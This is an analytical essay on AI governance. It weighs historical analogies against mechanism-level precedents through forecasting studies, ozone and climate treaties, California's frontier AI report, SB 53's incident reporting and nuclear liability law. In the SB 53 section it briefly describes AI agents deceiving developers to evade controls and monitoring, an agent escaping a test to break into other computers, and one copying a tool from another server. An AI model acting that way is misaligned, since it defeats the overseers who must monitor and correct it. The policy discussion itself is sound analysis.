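*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports a test in which experts predicted what the parties would decide in eight conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over water. Without any procedure, they were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, they were right 46% of the time. Among experts who thought of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of forecasts were correct. Working with other people made no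 difference to accuracy.

An improvement from 32% to 46% is useful, but more than half of the forecasts are still wrong. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, because Green and Armstrong could not assign relevant experience at random. An expert who has been through a similar dispute and can name another probably knows more about disputes in general, and might have done better under any method.

Two later studies tested a simpler version, in which experts list and rate cases but make the forecast themselves. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to predict the results of two policies in a European Union country, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that trained parents in internet safety. For example, the experts had to predict what percentage of eligible students would buy a laptop.

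| Method | Experts | Improvement over unaided judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Listing and rating past cases | 20 | 8.4% |
| Two anonymous rounds, with feedback in between (the Delphi method) | 10 | 27% |
| A discussion over dinner, in which the group also compared past cases | 5 | 54.4% |

Analogies alone improved predictions only slightly. On average the experts thought of only one case per policy, and many thought of none. Those who came up with two or three seemed to do better, as in Green and Armstrong's study.

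The evidence for the large gains from the group methods seems weaker. There was only one dinner, so its success may have come from the five people who attended. The Delphi experts began with ordinary unaided forecasts, which on four of the five questions were already better than those of the 20 experts in the unaided group. Some of Delphi's advantage therefore existed before the experts revised their forecasts.

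In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou and colleagues asked 55 people with some expertise to predict the results of a real space mission, disguised so that nobody would recognise it. Forecasts that used analogies were again more accurate than unaided judgement, and those made after group discussion of the analogies were more accurate still. The paper also cites a review of ten comparisons in which structured analogies reduced errors by 40% on average. But Armstrong and Green wrote that review, and Nikolopoulos was an author of both later studies, so most of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers.

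The procedure can also go wrong at the first step, when experts suggest similar cases. Green and Armstrong applied it to what they called the "global warming alarm movement", asking experts with different viewpoints for analogies. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed" in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). One danger is the wording of the request. A person asked for past "alarms" will tend to remember false ones, while a person asked for past scientific warnings might also think of asbestos or leaded petrol. In AI, searches for "moral panics about technology" and "early warnings about dangerous technology" would likewise produce different lists and probably opposite forecasts.

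### The ozone treaties as a model for climate

These forecasts each concerned a single decision or project. Climate diplomacy is a test of a much larger comparison, in which negotiators used one regime as the model for another.

In 1985 governments signed a general convention in Vienna to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol set binding limits and deadlines for cutting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments later tightened the limits, every country joined, and production of CFCs almost stopped.

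Climate negotiators followed the same sequence. They agreed on a general convention in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set binding limits and dates for rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. This time the result was poor. The United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew, China and India had no binding limits, and global emissions kept rising.

The political scientist David Victor argued in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011) that climate negotiators had chosen the wrong model in the ozone treaties. A few companies made CFCs and could develop substitutes at a bearable cost, whereas greenhouse gases come from the energy that whole economies run on. A government can't promise a particular level of emissions with much confidence, because emissions depend on economic growth and fuel prices as well as on policy. Victor thought governments should promise policies they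 control, and that a small group of large emitters should begin and let others join on negotiated terms. He based this approach largely on trade agreements, which also began with few members and grew.

The main reply is that climate agreement would have been harder under any model. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols that cutting CFCs was worth it for the United States even if no other country did the same, whereas Kyoto would have cost the country more than it expected to gain. If that explains the outcome, a treaty modelled on trade would have met the same resistance.

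Later events partly support each side. The 2015 Paris Agreement dropped binding emission limits and let every country set its own target. Nearly all countries joined, but global emissions were still rising a decade later. This suggests the Kyoto format was not the only obstacle. Victor had wanted to begin with a small group, though, and Paris included everyone from the start, so the result does not refute him.

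The Kigali Amendment of 2016 gives Victor's argument more support. It amended the Montreal Protocol itself to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed on binding limits and dates for a climate problem that had a limited number of producers and available substitutes. This suggests that the ozone model depends on those conditions and that carbon dioxide did not meet them.

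Kyoto's negotiators also copied only part of the Montreal Protocol. Montreal restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. Kyoto had binding targets but no such restriction. Governments probably would not have accepted one, because it would have had to cover fossil fuels or almost everything made with them.

Binding ozone targets worked, but binding climate targets did not, so the comparison failed as a forecast. The reason climate targets failed is less certain because, as with the Baruch Plan, several causes were each sufficient. Victor's remedy also relies on a comparison with another regime, and nobody has tried it on a large enough scale to test it.

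### Choosing cases for AI

People who forecast AI governance would probably do better using several cases, chosen before they know which conclusion the cases support, than using one vivid case. Vermeer's four technologies are better than nuclear weapons alone, although Vermeer chose them because people were already proposing them as models for AI governance.

Suppose a government wants to know whether the United States and China will let each other's inspectors into their largest data centres within ten years. An analyst might list four past cases and rate how similar each is to this one. The ratings here are invented for illustration.

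| Past case | Similarity (out of 10) | Did the rivals accept inspectors? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile treaty of 1987 | 7 | Yes |
| US–Soviet arms talks of the early 1970s | 6 | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 6 | No |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 5 | No |

An analyst who used only the closest case would predict that the two countries will accept inspectors. If every case counts in proportion to its similarity, the chance of acceptance is 7 ÷ 24, or about 29%. Adding the 1997 chemical weapons treaty, whose members accept inspectors, would raise the chance to 12 ÷ 29, or about 41%, if its similarity rating were 5.

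Adding a single case changes the answer a good deal, so the analyst should fix the list of cases and the rule for combining them before calculating anything. People who disagree about AI should suggest the cases, including failures as well as famous successes. The ratings should depend on features that could plausibly have caused the outcome, such as whether each side had secrets that inspectors might see. Three of the four cases in the table involve the same two countries, so the four provide less information than four unrelated cases would.

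The question in the table also concerns one decision with a clear answer. The forecasting studies support using past cases for questions of this kind, though even there the gains were moderate. They don't show that anyone can use a list of cases to predict how a whole regime for AI will develop over decades.

None of these studies compares whole-case reasoning with mechanism-level reasoning, and no other study seems to either. The hospital studies measured what happened after people borrowed a procedure, and the forecasting studies measured predictions about disputes and projects, so their results can't be compared directly. A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could take policies that one field had borrowed from another, hide the names and results, and randomly assign forecasters to two groups. One group would read the full history of the source case, and the other would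 read an account of only the borrowed procedure and its support factors. Both groups would then predict whether the borrowed policy had worked.

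## What did California's AI policy take from each method?

There is no direct test of the two methods, but California offers a rough comparison. In 2025, a group of researchers there used both methods in one document, and state legislators drew on it for a law.

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety protocols and outside audits for the most expensive AI models. He then asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier AI. The group published its conclusions in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. The report takes no position on any particular bill.

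One part of the report draws broad principles from the histories of the internet, tobacco and energy. Another examines existing systems for reporting *adverse events* (harmful or unexpected events) and identifies the choices a state would face in setting one up for AI. The part on reporting clearly uses mechanism-level precedents. The histories fit whole-technology analogy only loosely, because the tobacco and energy histories are more about industries than technologies, describing what companies did once they knew their products were dangerous.

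### Three histories

Bommasani and colleagues use the internet to argue that early design choices are hard to undo. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes and warned that most operating systems were too disorganised to secure. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, but it got out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted the student, but the security weaknesses remained.

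Vermeer used the internet as a model for light regulation, on the grounds that people foresaw few serious risks at the start. The two studies emphasise different parts of the internet's history and draw nearly opposite lessons. California's account shows that the design flaws lasted, but not that regulators in the 1970s would have known which design to require.

In the tobacco case, outside researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but they emphasised doubt in public. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that AI developers should disclose what they know about risks and that independent experts should check it. The history supports independent checking more than disclosure, because much of the evidence against smoking was already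 public and the companies delayed action by disputing it.

The energy case is similar. In 1968 a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues argue that third-party assessment could have helped policymakers act sooner. They may be right, but they also note that independent academics were making similar projections at the time. Governments had outside evidence and still did little, probably in part because cutting emissions was expensive.

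The choice of cases also favours regulation. The researchers looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and added short accounts of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, where they think regulation worked well. They included no case like the American encryption controls, which hurt domestic companies without stopping determined foreign users.

The tobacco and energy histories are most useful for the mechanism they share, in which a company knows more than the public about its product's dangers and can profit from keeping quiet. Researchers can look for this mechanism directly in AI. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored major AI developers on how much they disclosed. The average was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of their models after release. These scores are better evidence about AI companies than the history of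 tobacco is, though they don't show that any company is hiding a known danger.

### Lessons from existing reporting systems

For incident reporting, Bommasani and colleagues list four design parameters: which events to report, what to say about them, who reports and who receives the information. They looked at systems for aircraft, vaccines and cybersecurity, among others, and made four recommendations:

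- Start with a small, tightly defined set of harms, then review the reports regularly and change the criteria if necessary.
- Require developers to report, and let users report voluntarily.
- Share reports with agencies that have expertise and authority over the harm in question.
- Use existing legal powers where they are enough.

They also name several support factors. Reporting works best when companies and regulators both want to reduce the risk, and when the agency has enough staff to read the reports and can easily change the rules. They warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it. Reporting can also be expensive, and one estimate puts the cost of running the US government's mandatory cyber-incident reporting in the billions of dollars over ten years.

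They propose that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This proposal is weak because testing before release may miss rare harms, as even large drug trials do. That is why the FDA keeps collecting reports after it approves a drug.

The California report's proposal to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting matches recommendations from CSET and from Gailmard and colleagues. It isn't independent support for those recommendations, because Gailmard and Spence helped write the report, which also cites CSET's work.

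The table applies the five tests of a transferable finding to both parts.

| | The three histories | Existing reporting systems |
|---|---|---|
| Main conclusion | Act early, require disclosure and have outsiders check it | Require developers to report a few serious harms, and let others report voluntarily |
| Is it specific? | Only in outline | More so, but with no definition of an incident and no deadline |
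| Does it state its conditions? | Partly: disclosure needs independent checks | Yes: staff, shared interests and rules that are easy to change |
| Can it be wrong? | Hardly, in the case of "early choices matter" | Yes, for example if developers don't comply |
| Can someone act on it? | Yes, the legislature | Yes, the legislature and a state agency |
| Does it work? | Unknown for AI | Unknown for AI, with a mixed record elsewhere |

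The reporting proposals do better on the first three tests, but by less than one might expect. They don't define an incident, so a legislator still has to decide what counts as one, which is the most important choice.

### What the critics said

The working group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each contributed at least a quarter of them. Bommasani and colleagues summarise the criticism without naming the critics or counting how many made each point, so readers cannot tell how common any objection was.

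Some critics thought the histories were unfair to AI companies, which publish safety reports, invite outsiders to test their models and sometimes release the weights. Others said the cases mostly described successful policies and left out failures. Complaints about incident reporting were more practical. Critics wanted precise definitions of terms such as "adverse event" and "harm", and said that a statewide database would be difficult to run and that reporting would impose costs on those required to do it.

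The authors kept the tobacco and energy cases. The final version says they don't mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives. Their list of changes omits this disclaimer but mentions a fuller discussion of incentives and of how state and federal rules interact. In the part on reporting, they put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, warned that too many separate systems could make people tired of reporting, and mentioned the immunity that aviation offers. They still did not define an incident.

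The charge of unfairness is as hard to settle as other disputes over resemblance. It is also partly irrelevant, because a company that discloses voluntarily can stop at any time. Anthropic, an AI developer, later made this argument to the legislature, writing that without a law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The complaint about definitions was easier to resolve because it only required the legislature to write one, which it did.

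### Senate Bill 53

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, also wrote this one. SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it has stricter rules for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

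The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack.
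3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of the model. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office doesn't have to review what they send. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

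The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential and normally due every three months.

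Employees who work on these risks are legally protected if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. A late amendment removed the legal protection for outside contractors, including those who test models for dangerous behaviour.

Only the fourth type of incident can occur without causing injury or catastrophic damage, so the law leaves out most near misses. It would not require a report on the invented agent that copied a tool from another server during a test. A developer whose agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers would have to report this only if the incident caused death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if the agent's deception met the fourth definition. Otherwise, the developer might still mention the escape in its confidential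 summary of internal risks.

In July 2025, the bill would have required a developer to report any theft of its model's weights, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage, and by then it may be too late to prevent the harm.

### Influence and resemblance

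Wiener said in July that the bill was "drawing recommendations from Governor Newsom's working group report". The committee wrote that the bill sought to implement the group's recommendations, and quoted the report at length. In July the bill's official subject was still a public computing cluster, foundation models and whistleblowers, which suggests Wiener added the disclosure and reporting duties late, around the time the report came out.

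These statements are good evidence that legislators used the report to justify the bill, but weaker evidence that they got their ideas from it. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, audits, whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, and the committee also names SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act as inspirations. The table compares individual parts of the bill with what the working group wrote.

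| Part of the bill | What the working group wrote | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Public risk reports | Tobacco shows the need for disclosure | The committee quotes the tobacco passage |
| Independent audits from 2030, later removed | Energy shows the need for outside checks | The committee quotes the energy passage |
| Developers must report and the public may | Combine mandatory and voluntary reporting | The committee quotes the recommendation |
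| A narrow list of incidents | Start with a narrow list | Resemblance: the final cuts answered opponents' concerns |
| Alert within 24 hours | No deadline | The committee had compared the bill with one in New York |
| A minimum revenue | Avoid thresholds based on a company's general size | The bill goes against the advice |

Legislators used both methods in their arguments, and the bill's draft findings included a sentence from the energy history about unequal access to information. But they drew on the histories selectively. The committee used the tobacco case to support public risk reports, although Bommasani and colleagues had said that it shows disclosure is not enough on its own. The committee used the energy case to support annual independent audits and claimed that earlier audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis. Bommasani and colleagues had said only that outside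 assessment could have led to more thoughtful decisions. By September the legislature had dropped the audits and kept the disclosure, although the tobacco history better supported independent checking.

The design parameters came from more varied sources. The working group did not recommend a deadline for reports. The 24-hour rule came after the committee compared California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident with the 72 hours allowed by a New York bill, and asked whether 15 days was quick enough in an emergency. The committee took the original revenue threshold of $100 million from a proposal by Anthropic. Industry groups opposed to the bill then quoted the working group's warning that small companies can also build dangerous models.

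The narrow list of incidents seems to follow directly from the working group's advice, but the group also wanted the agency to review the reports and change the criteria as it learned more. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of an incident.

The change of recipient bears at most a slight resemblance to aviation's system. Under the July version, developers would have reported to the Attorney General, who would also have brought cases against them. The final law sends the reports to an emergency office instead, which is a step towards the separation between NASA and the FAA. However, the committee does not mention aviation, and the law doesn't offer the waiver of penalties that makes pilots want to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure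 Law* (2025) also says that either office may pass the reports to other parts of the government, so the Attorney General can still see them.

### What the reports can show

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 but did not require anyone to publish results that year. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the legislature an annual summary, starting on 1 January 2027. The summary will combine the reports and leave out names, so it may not show whether a developer reported a particular escape.

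As in hospitals, the number of reports will be hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count of AI incidents also depends on how widely people use AI. If the first summary shows no incidents, frontier AI may have been safe, developers may have failed to report, or harmful events may have fallen outside the narrow definition.

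The EU's reporting duties cover more companies than California's. Under the AI Act, as Mengesha and colleagues describe it, suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report them to the EU's AI Office. By default, a model falls in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But nobody has to combine or publish the reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms.

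The EU is no longer the only jurisdiction that requires AI-specific incident reporting. Mengesha and colleagues also count California and New York, whose law applies from 2027, and say that no other jurisdiction had such a requirement as of May 2026. They describe both state laws as covering security breaches, but California's covers only breaches that lead to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

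### Why enactment is weak evidence

California turned the main reporting recommendation from mechanism-level research into law, but the legislature removed independent audits, which are also a mechanism. The bill is therefore weak evidence that mechanism-level research works better. The parts that survived placed a fairly light burden on the companies. Anthropic said in its letter of support that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. The bill's history suggests that modest procedures are easier to enact than demanding ones, whichever method produced them.

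Wiener also had a political reason to cite the report. Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill and then commissioned the working group, so a new bill that followed its advice was harder for him to reject. This would have been true even if the report had contained only histories or only reporting procedures.

Enacting a rule does not show that it reduces harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. States that copy it now will adopt a procedure before anyone knows how well it works, as hospitals did when they copied incident reporting from aviation.

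State officials could first compare the confidential reports with incidents that became known through other sources, such as journalists, whistleblowers or the companies' own announcements. They could count how many of these incidents met the legal definition, and how many of those the developers had reported on time, without publishing any company's secrets. This would measure compliance and show which incidents the definition misses, but it would not show whether reporting prevents harm.

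## Why do researchers disagree about what to compare?

California's working group used both methods in one document, but most researchers prefer one, and some argue against the other. Researchers often agree about the historical facts but differ over what a comparison is for, which danger worries them most, and how unusual a technology they expect AI to become.

### Raising an alarm or writing a rule

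Hatz defends broad nuclear comparisons partly because they put ambitious ideas on the agenda. One example in Hatz's review is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Under this proposal, states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold essential inputs such as chips from states that don't join. Emery-Xu and colleagues go further and revive the 1946 idea of international control. They admit it has no modern precedent, but argue that new technologies may need governance on that scale.

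Neither proposal is much use to an official drafting a law. Wei and Heim wrote their study of incident reporting for that official, who needs to know who must report what, and to whom. The best reply on Hatz's side is that nobody drafts rules for a problem until governments decide to tackle it.

This disagreement is partly a misunderstanding, because the two kinds of work serve different purposes. It becomes a real problem when people use one kind for the other's purpose. For example, "an IAEA for AI" can be a reasonable way to say that AI needs international oversight but a poor plan for an agency.

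### Rival states or unsafe products

People who worry about a race between the United States and China have few tested procedures to study, so they tend to study the Cold War as a whole, while people who worry about a faulty hiring tool can choose among many such procedures, including drug approval and aircraft certification. This probably explains why Hatz found the work on domestic safety more optimistic. *Beyond Training* found a similar divide, with many mechanisms close to ready for domestic use but none adequate against a highly capable state.

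Ding's work, as Hatz describes it, shows why rivalry can make safety measures harder to share. Ding studied American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple measures were fairly easy to share, but more complex ones required a lot of trust, because they involved close technical cooperation in which each side risked revealing secrets. Ding applies this finding to a proposed AI version of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

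Researchers who study rivalry between states can fairly object that having many domestic mechanisms to draw on doesn't make domestic harms the bigger problem. The best reply is that international agreements often depend on domestic rules, as IAEA checks on private power stations do. A government that can't find out what its own AI companies are doing will struggle to prove anything about them to a rival.

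### How ordinary is AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and contrast this with treating AI as something like a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan develop the idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society.

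If Kapoor and colleagues are right, existing institutions will still matter for a long time, so their procedures are worth studying. But the researchers don't want to preserve those procedures as they are. When someone points out that clinical trials will slow down AI-designed drugs, they ask whether testing could become faster, for instance through computer simulation. They also rely on whole-technology analogies themselves, comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

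Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, take superintelligence much more seriously as a near-term strategic problem. In Hatz's summary, they treat nuclear weapons as a precedent for a technology that forces states to rethink their strategy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast of superintelligence, expects it to be similarly powerful. He believes AI's goals are unknowable and dangerous, a view the magazine Prospect contrasts with Narayanan and Kapoor's. For someone who expects superintelligence soon, a procedure that takes ten years to mature may be useless, even if it works well in medicine.

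Kapoor and colleagues reply that such forecasts often ignore the organisations, laws and habits that slow a technology down. Their opponents can answer that a superintelligent system might find ways around these obstacles. We can't settle this from history, because no past technology was more intelligent than the people governing it. The nuclear comparison has this problem too, since a bomb has no goals of its own.

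Evidence about AI itself could narrow the disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, an ability that would bring forecasts of rapid self-improvement closer to coming true. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, and hard to understand one worldview while committed to another (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025).

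### What each method tends to miss

The main objection to studying single mechanisms is that researchers mostly find the ones that survived. Mature institutions have manuals, statistics and staff who answer questions, while failed ones leave little behind. Researchers may then describe how an institution works today without explaining how it came to exist. Congress strengthened the FDA after people had died, and the IAEA got its Additional Protocol after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. Someone who copies the present rules may assume that a legislature would adopt them without a crisis.

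The method also favours modest proposals. A survey of working institutions could not have produced the idea of an international authority that owns all dangerous nuclear plants, because no such authority has existed. Researchers can reduce this bias by including failures, as Wei and Heim did with the railway reporting system that most companies never joined. They can also argue that modest proposals get enacted. But if AI is as dangerous as Hendrycks and Kokotajlo fear, a rule that is easy to enact may be far too weak.

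The main objection to whole-technology comparisons is that there are too few cases to account for the many ways technologies differ. If four features matter, such as whether a technology is dangerous and whether it is expensive to build, and each is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations. Vermeer's four technologies can cover at most four of them, so a researcher has to guess about the rest. Hatz also reports Zaidi and Dafoe's concern that the historical record of the nuclear case may be biased.

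Nuclear history alone offers so many cases that researchers can easily pick a convenient one. Hatz's 43 works use the physicists' warnings before 1945, Eisenhower's offer to share peaceful technology, the arms treaties and the regulation of power stations. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses civilian nuclear power, partly because critics had objected to comparisons with weapons. That seems sensible for a paper on accidents, but a reader can't tell from one paper how many other comparisons would have led to different conclusions. As in forecasting, the best defence against picking convenient cases is to choose them before drawing the lesson.

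### The bargain behind nuclear liability

Nuclear liability law is a good test of whether a mechanism can be separated from its regime, because several researchers want to use parts of it for AI.

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to possess and use large amounts of nuclear fuel, but the companies could not buy enough insurance. A major accident was unlikely, but the claims from one could have far exceeded any available policy. Power companies and their suppliers said they would probably stay out of the industry without some limit on liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021).

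Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to remove that obstacle and to make sure that victims of an accident would receive compensation. For any one accident, the Act combined three things:

- **Insurance.** The reactor's owner had to carry $60 million of cover, the most that private insurers would sell.
- **Indemnity.** The government promised to pay up to $500 million more.
- **A cap.** The industry's total liability stopped at $560 million, the sum of the two.

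The government therefore backed 89% of the money at first, but its share later fell. A 1965 amendment reduced the indemnity by a dollar for every dollar of extra private cover. In 1975 Congress required reactor owners to contribute to a shared pool after any accident too big for the first layer of insurance. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in 1982, insurance and the pool together exceeded $560 million, which effectively ended the indemnity for large reactors.

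In 1966, Congress also made it easier for victims to claim compensation. After an accident that the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a victim has to prove the injury or damage, its cost, and that the released radioactive material caused it, but not that anyone was at fault (*strict liability*).

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear site currently carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident caused more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors would pay up to about $158 million per reactor, or $166 million with a surcharge. The insurance and these payments total about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. If damages exceeded the total, Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act doesn't specify a source for the money.

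Supporters say the Act gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst possible accidents. Both can cite Three Mile Island, the worst American reactor accident, in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer of cover. The system handled that accident, but no accident has tested the pool or the cap. The highest estimate that Arceneaux and colleagues collected for the off-site costs of the most severe accidents at American plants was $56.8 billion, more than three times the cap.

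Congress acted before any major reactor accident, which partly contradicts the idea that strong rules always need a disaster first. But Congress did need a bargain. Companies wanted a cap before they would build, so Congress could offer one in exchange for compulsory insurance.

### What Trout would keep for AI

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A developer that could not pay for all the harm it might cause is *judgment-proof*, and so has too little reason to prevent that harm. Trout also expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the risks. Compulsory insurance would turn an uncertain future loss into a premium that every developer has to pay now.

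| Part of the nuclear system | Does Trout keep it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | A clear definition of the accident, and someone to apply it |
| One party pays | Yes, but the developer, not the operator | That party's control over the risk |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Insurers who will sell enough cover |
| Cap on liability | Yes | Money to pay victims up to the cap |
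| Shared industry pool | Suggests an insurer owned by its members instead | Enough companies that can pay |
| Government indemnity | Leaves it to a separate paper | A legislature willing to pay |
| Safety regulation | Expects insurance to complement it | A capable regulator |

Strict liability is the easiest part to separate from the rest. The nuclear industry operated for years before Congress added it, and a legislature could apply it to AI without capping liability. But it would be difficult to define what counts as an accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which "AI incidents" insurance should cover. In nuclear law, the NRC decides whether an accident qualifies, and it can measure radiation to do so. For AI, a legislature would have to create both the test and the authority to apply it.

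Trout also changes who is liable. Under Price-Anderson, the reactor's owner is liable even if the manufacturer made the mistake. Trout makes the AI developer liable instead, because users have less control over a model as it becomes more autonomous. This makes sense when the developer runs the model on its own servers, but it is harder to defend if the developer has published the weights and a stranger has removed the safeguards.

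The liability cap depends more on the other parts than they do on each other. In 1957 it equalled the money that insurers and the government had promised. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a minimum of about $2 billion of cover, and reports that insurers would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million without intervention. If a legislature combined a $200 billion cap with $2 billion of insurance, the insurance would cover 1% of the liability, and victims would depend on whatever the developer had left for the rest.

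A shared pool could fill some of the gap, but AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. Reactor owners could raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor. Five AI developers, including the one that had just caused the disaster, would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount.

Insurance premiums would also provide only part of the missing incentive. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $500 million. A fair premium for $2 billion of cover would be $20 million a year. Even at 10% of the cover, at the high end of what insurers told Trout they might charge for smaller policies, the premium would be only $200 million.

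Trout therefore relies less on price than on what insurers would require of their customers. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that writes all US nuclear liability policies, inspects reactors and charges more for those it considers riskier. A 1981 study of its premiums found that they implied about one serious accident per 400 years of a reactor's operation. The leading government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

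This is good evidence that specialised insurers can judge a rare danger, but the arrangement depends on supporting conditions. One is that nuclear insurers don't have to fear losing customers to a less demanding competitor. Trout wants to recreate this for AI with one specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers, and would stop large companies from using their own insurance subsidiaries. The nuclear industry also inspects its own members through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one company ignored its warnings, the Institute took them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of two executives. The warnings probably carried more weight because the NRC could act on them.

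Trout discusses an objection from Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers could price the risk of a particular AI company, given how much they have struggled with cyberattacks. Trout replies that insurers can still refuse cover to companies without certain safeguards and charge more for larger operations. This answers only part of the objection, because insurers have to know which safeguards work, and Trout's own survey finds that they handle unforeseen dangers badly. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the article.

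Parts of nuclear liability can be copied without the whole regime, but the cap should not be copied without money to back it. Congress would also gain less from offering AI companies a cap. Nuclear companies held back until Congress limited their liability, whereas AI companies have built frontier models without any such limit. Even with a cap, AI companies might resist strict liability and compulsory insurance.

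### Combining the two methods

Price-Anderson suggests that researchers can combine the methods by using a regime's history to find out what conditions a mechanism needed, then studying the mechanism itself to work out the design.

For AI liability, the historical questions would include why companies accepted the law, what the government contributed at first, and what allowed it to withdraw. The design questions would cover the definition of an accident, who pays, the cap and the order in which different funds pay out. Together they might lead to a proposal like this one:

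1. Developers buy as much catastrophe insurance as the market will sell.
2. The government covers a fixed further amount, for a fee and on condition that developers meet safety requirements.
3. The government's share falls by a dollar for every dollar of new private cover.
4. If private cover stops growing, the legislature reviews the arrangement instead of letting victims bear the difference.

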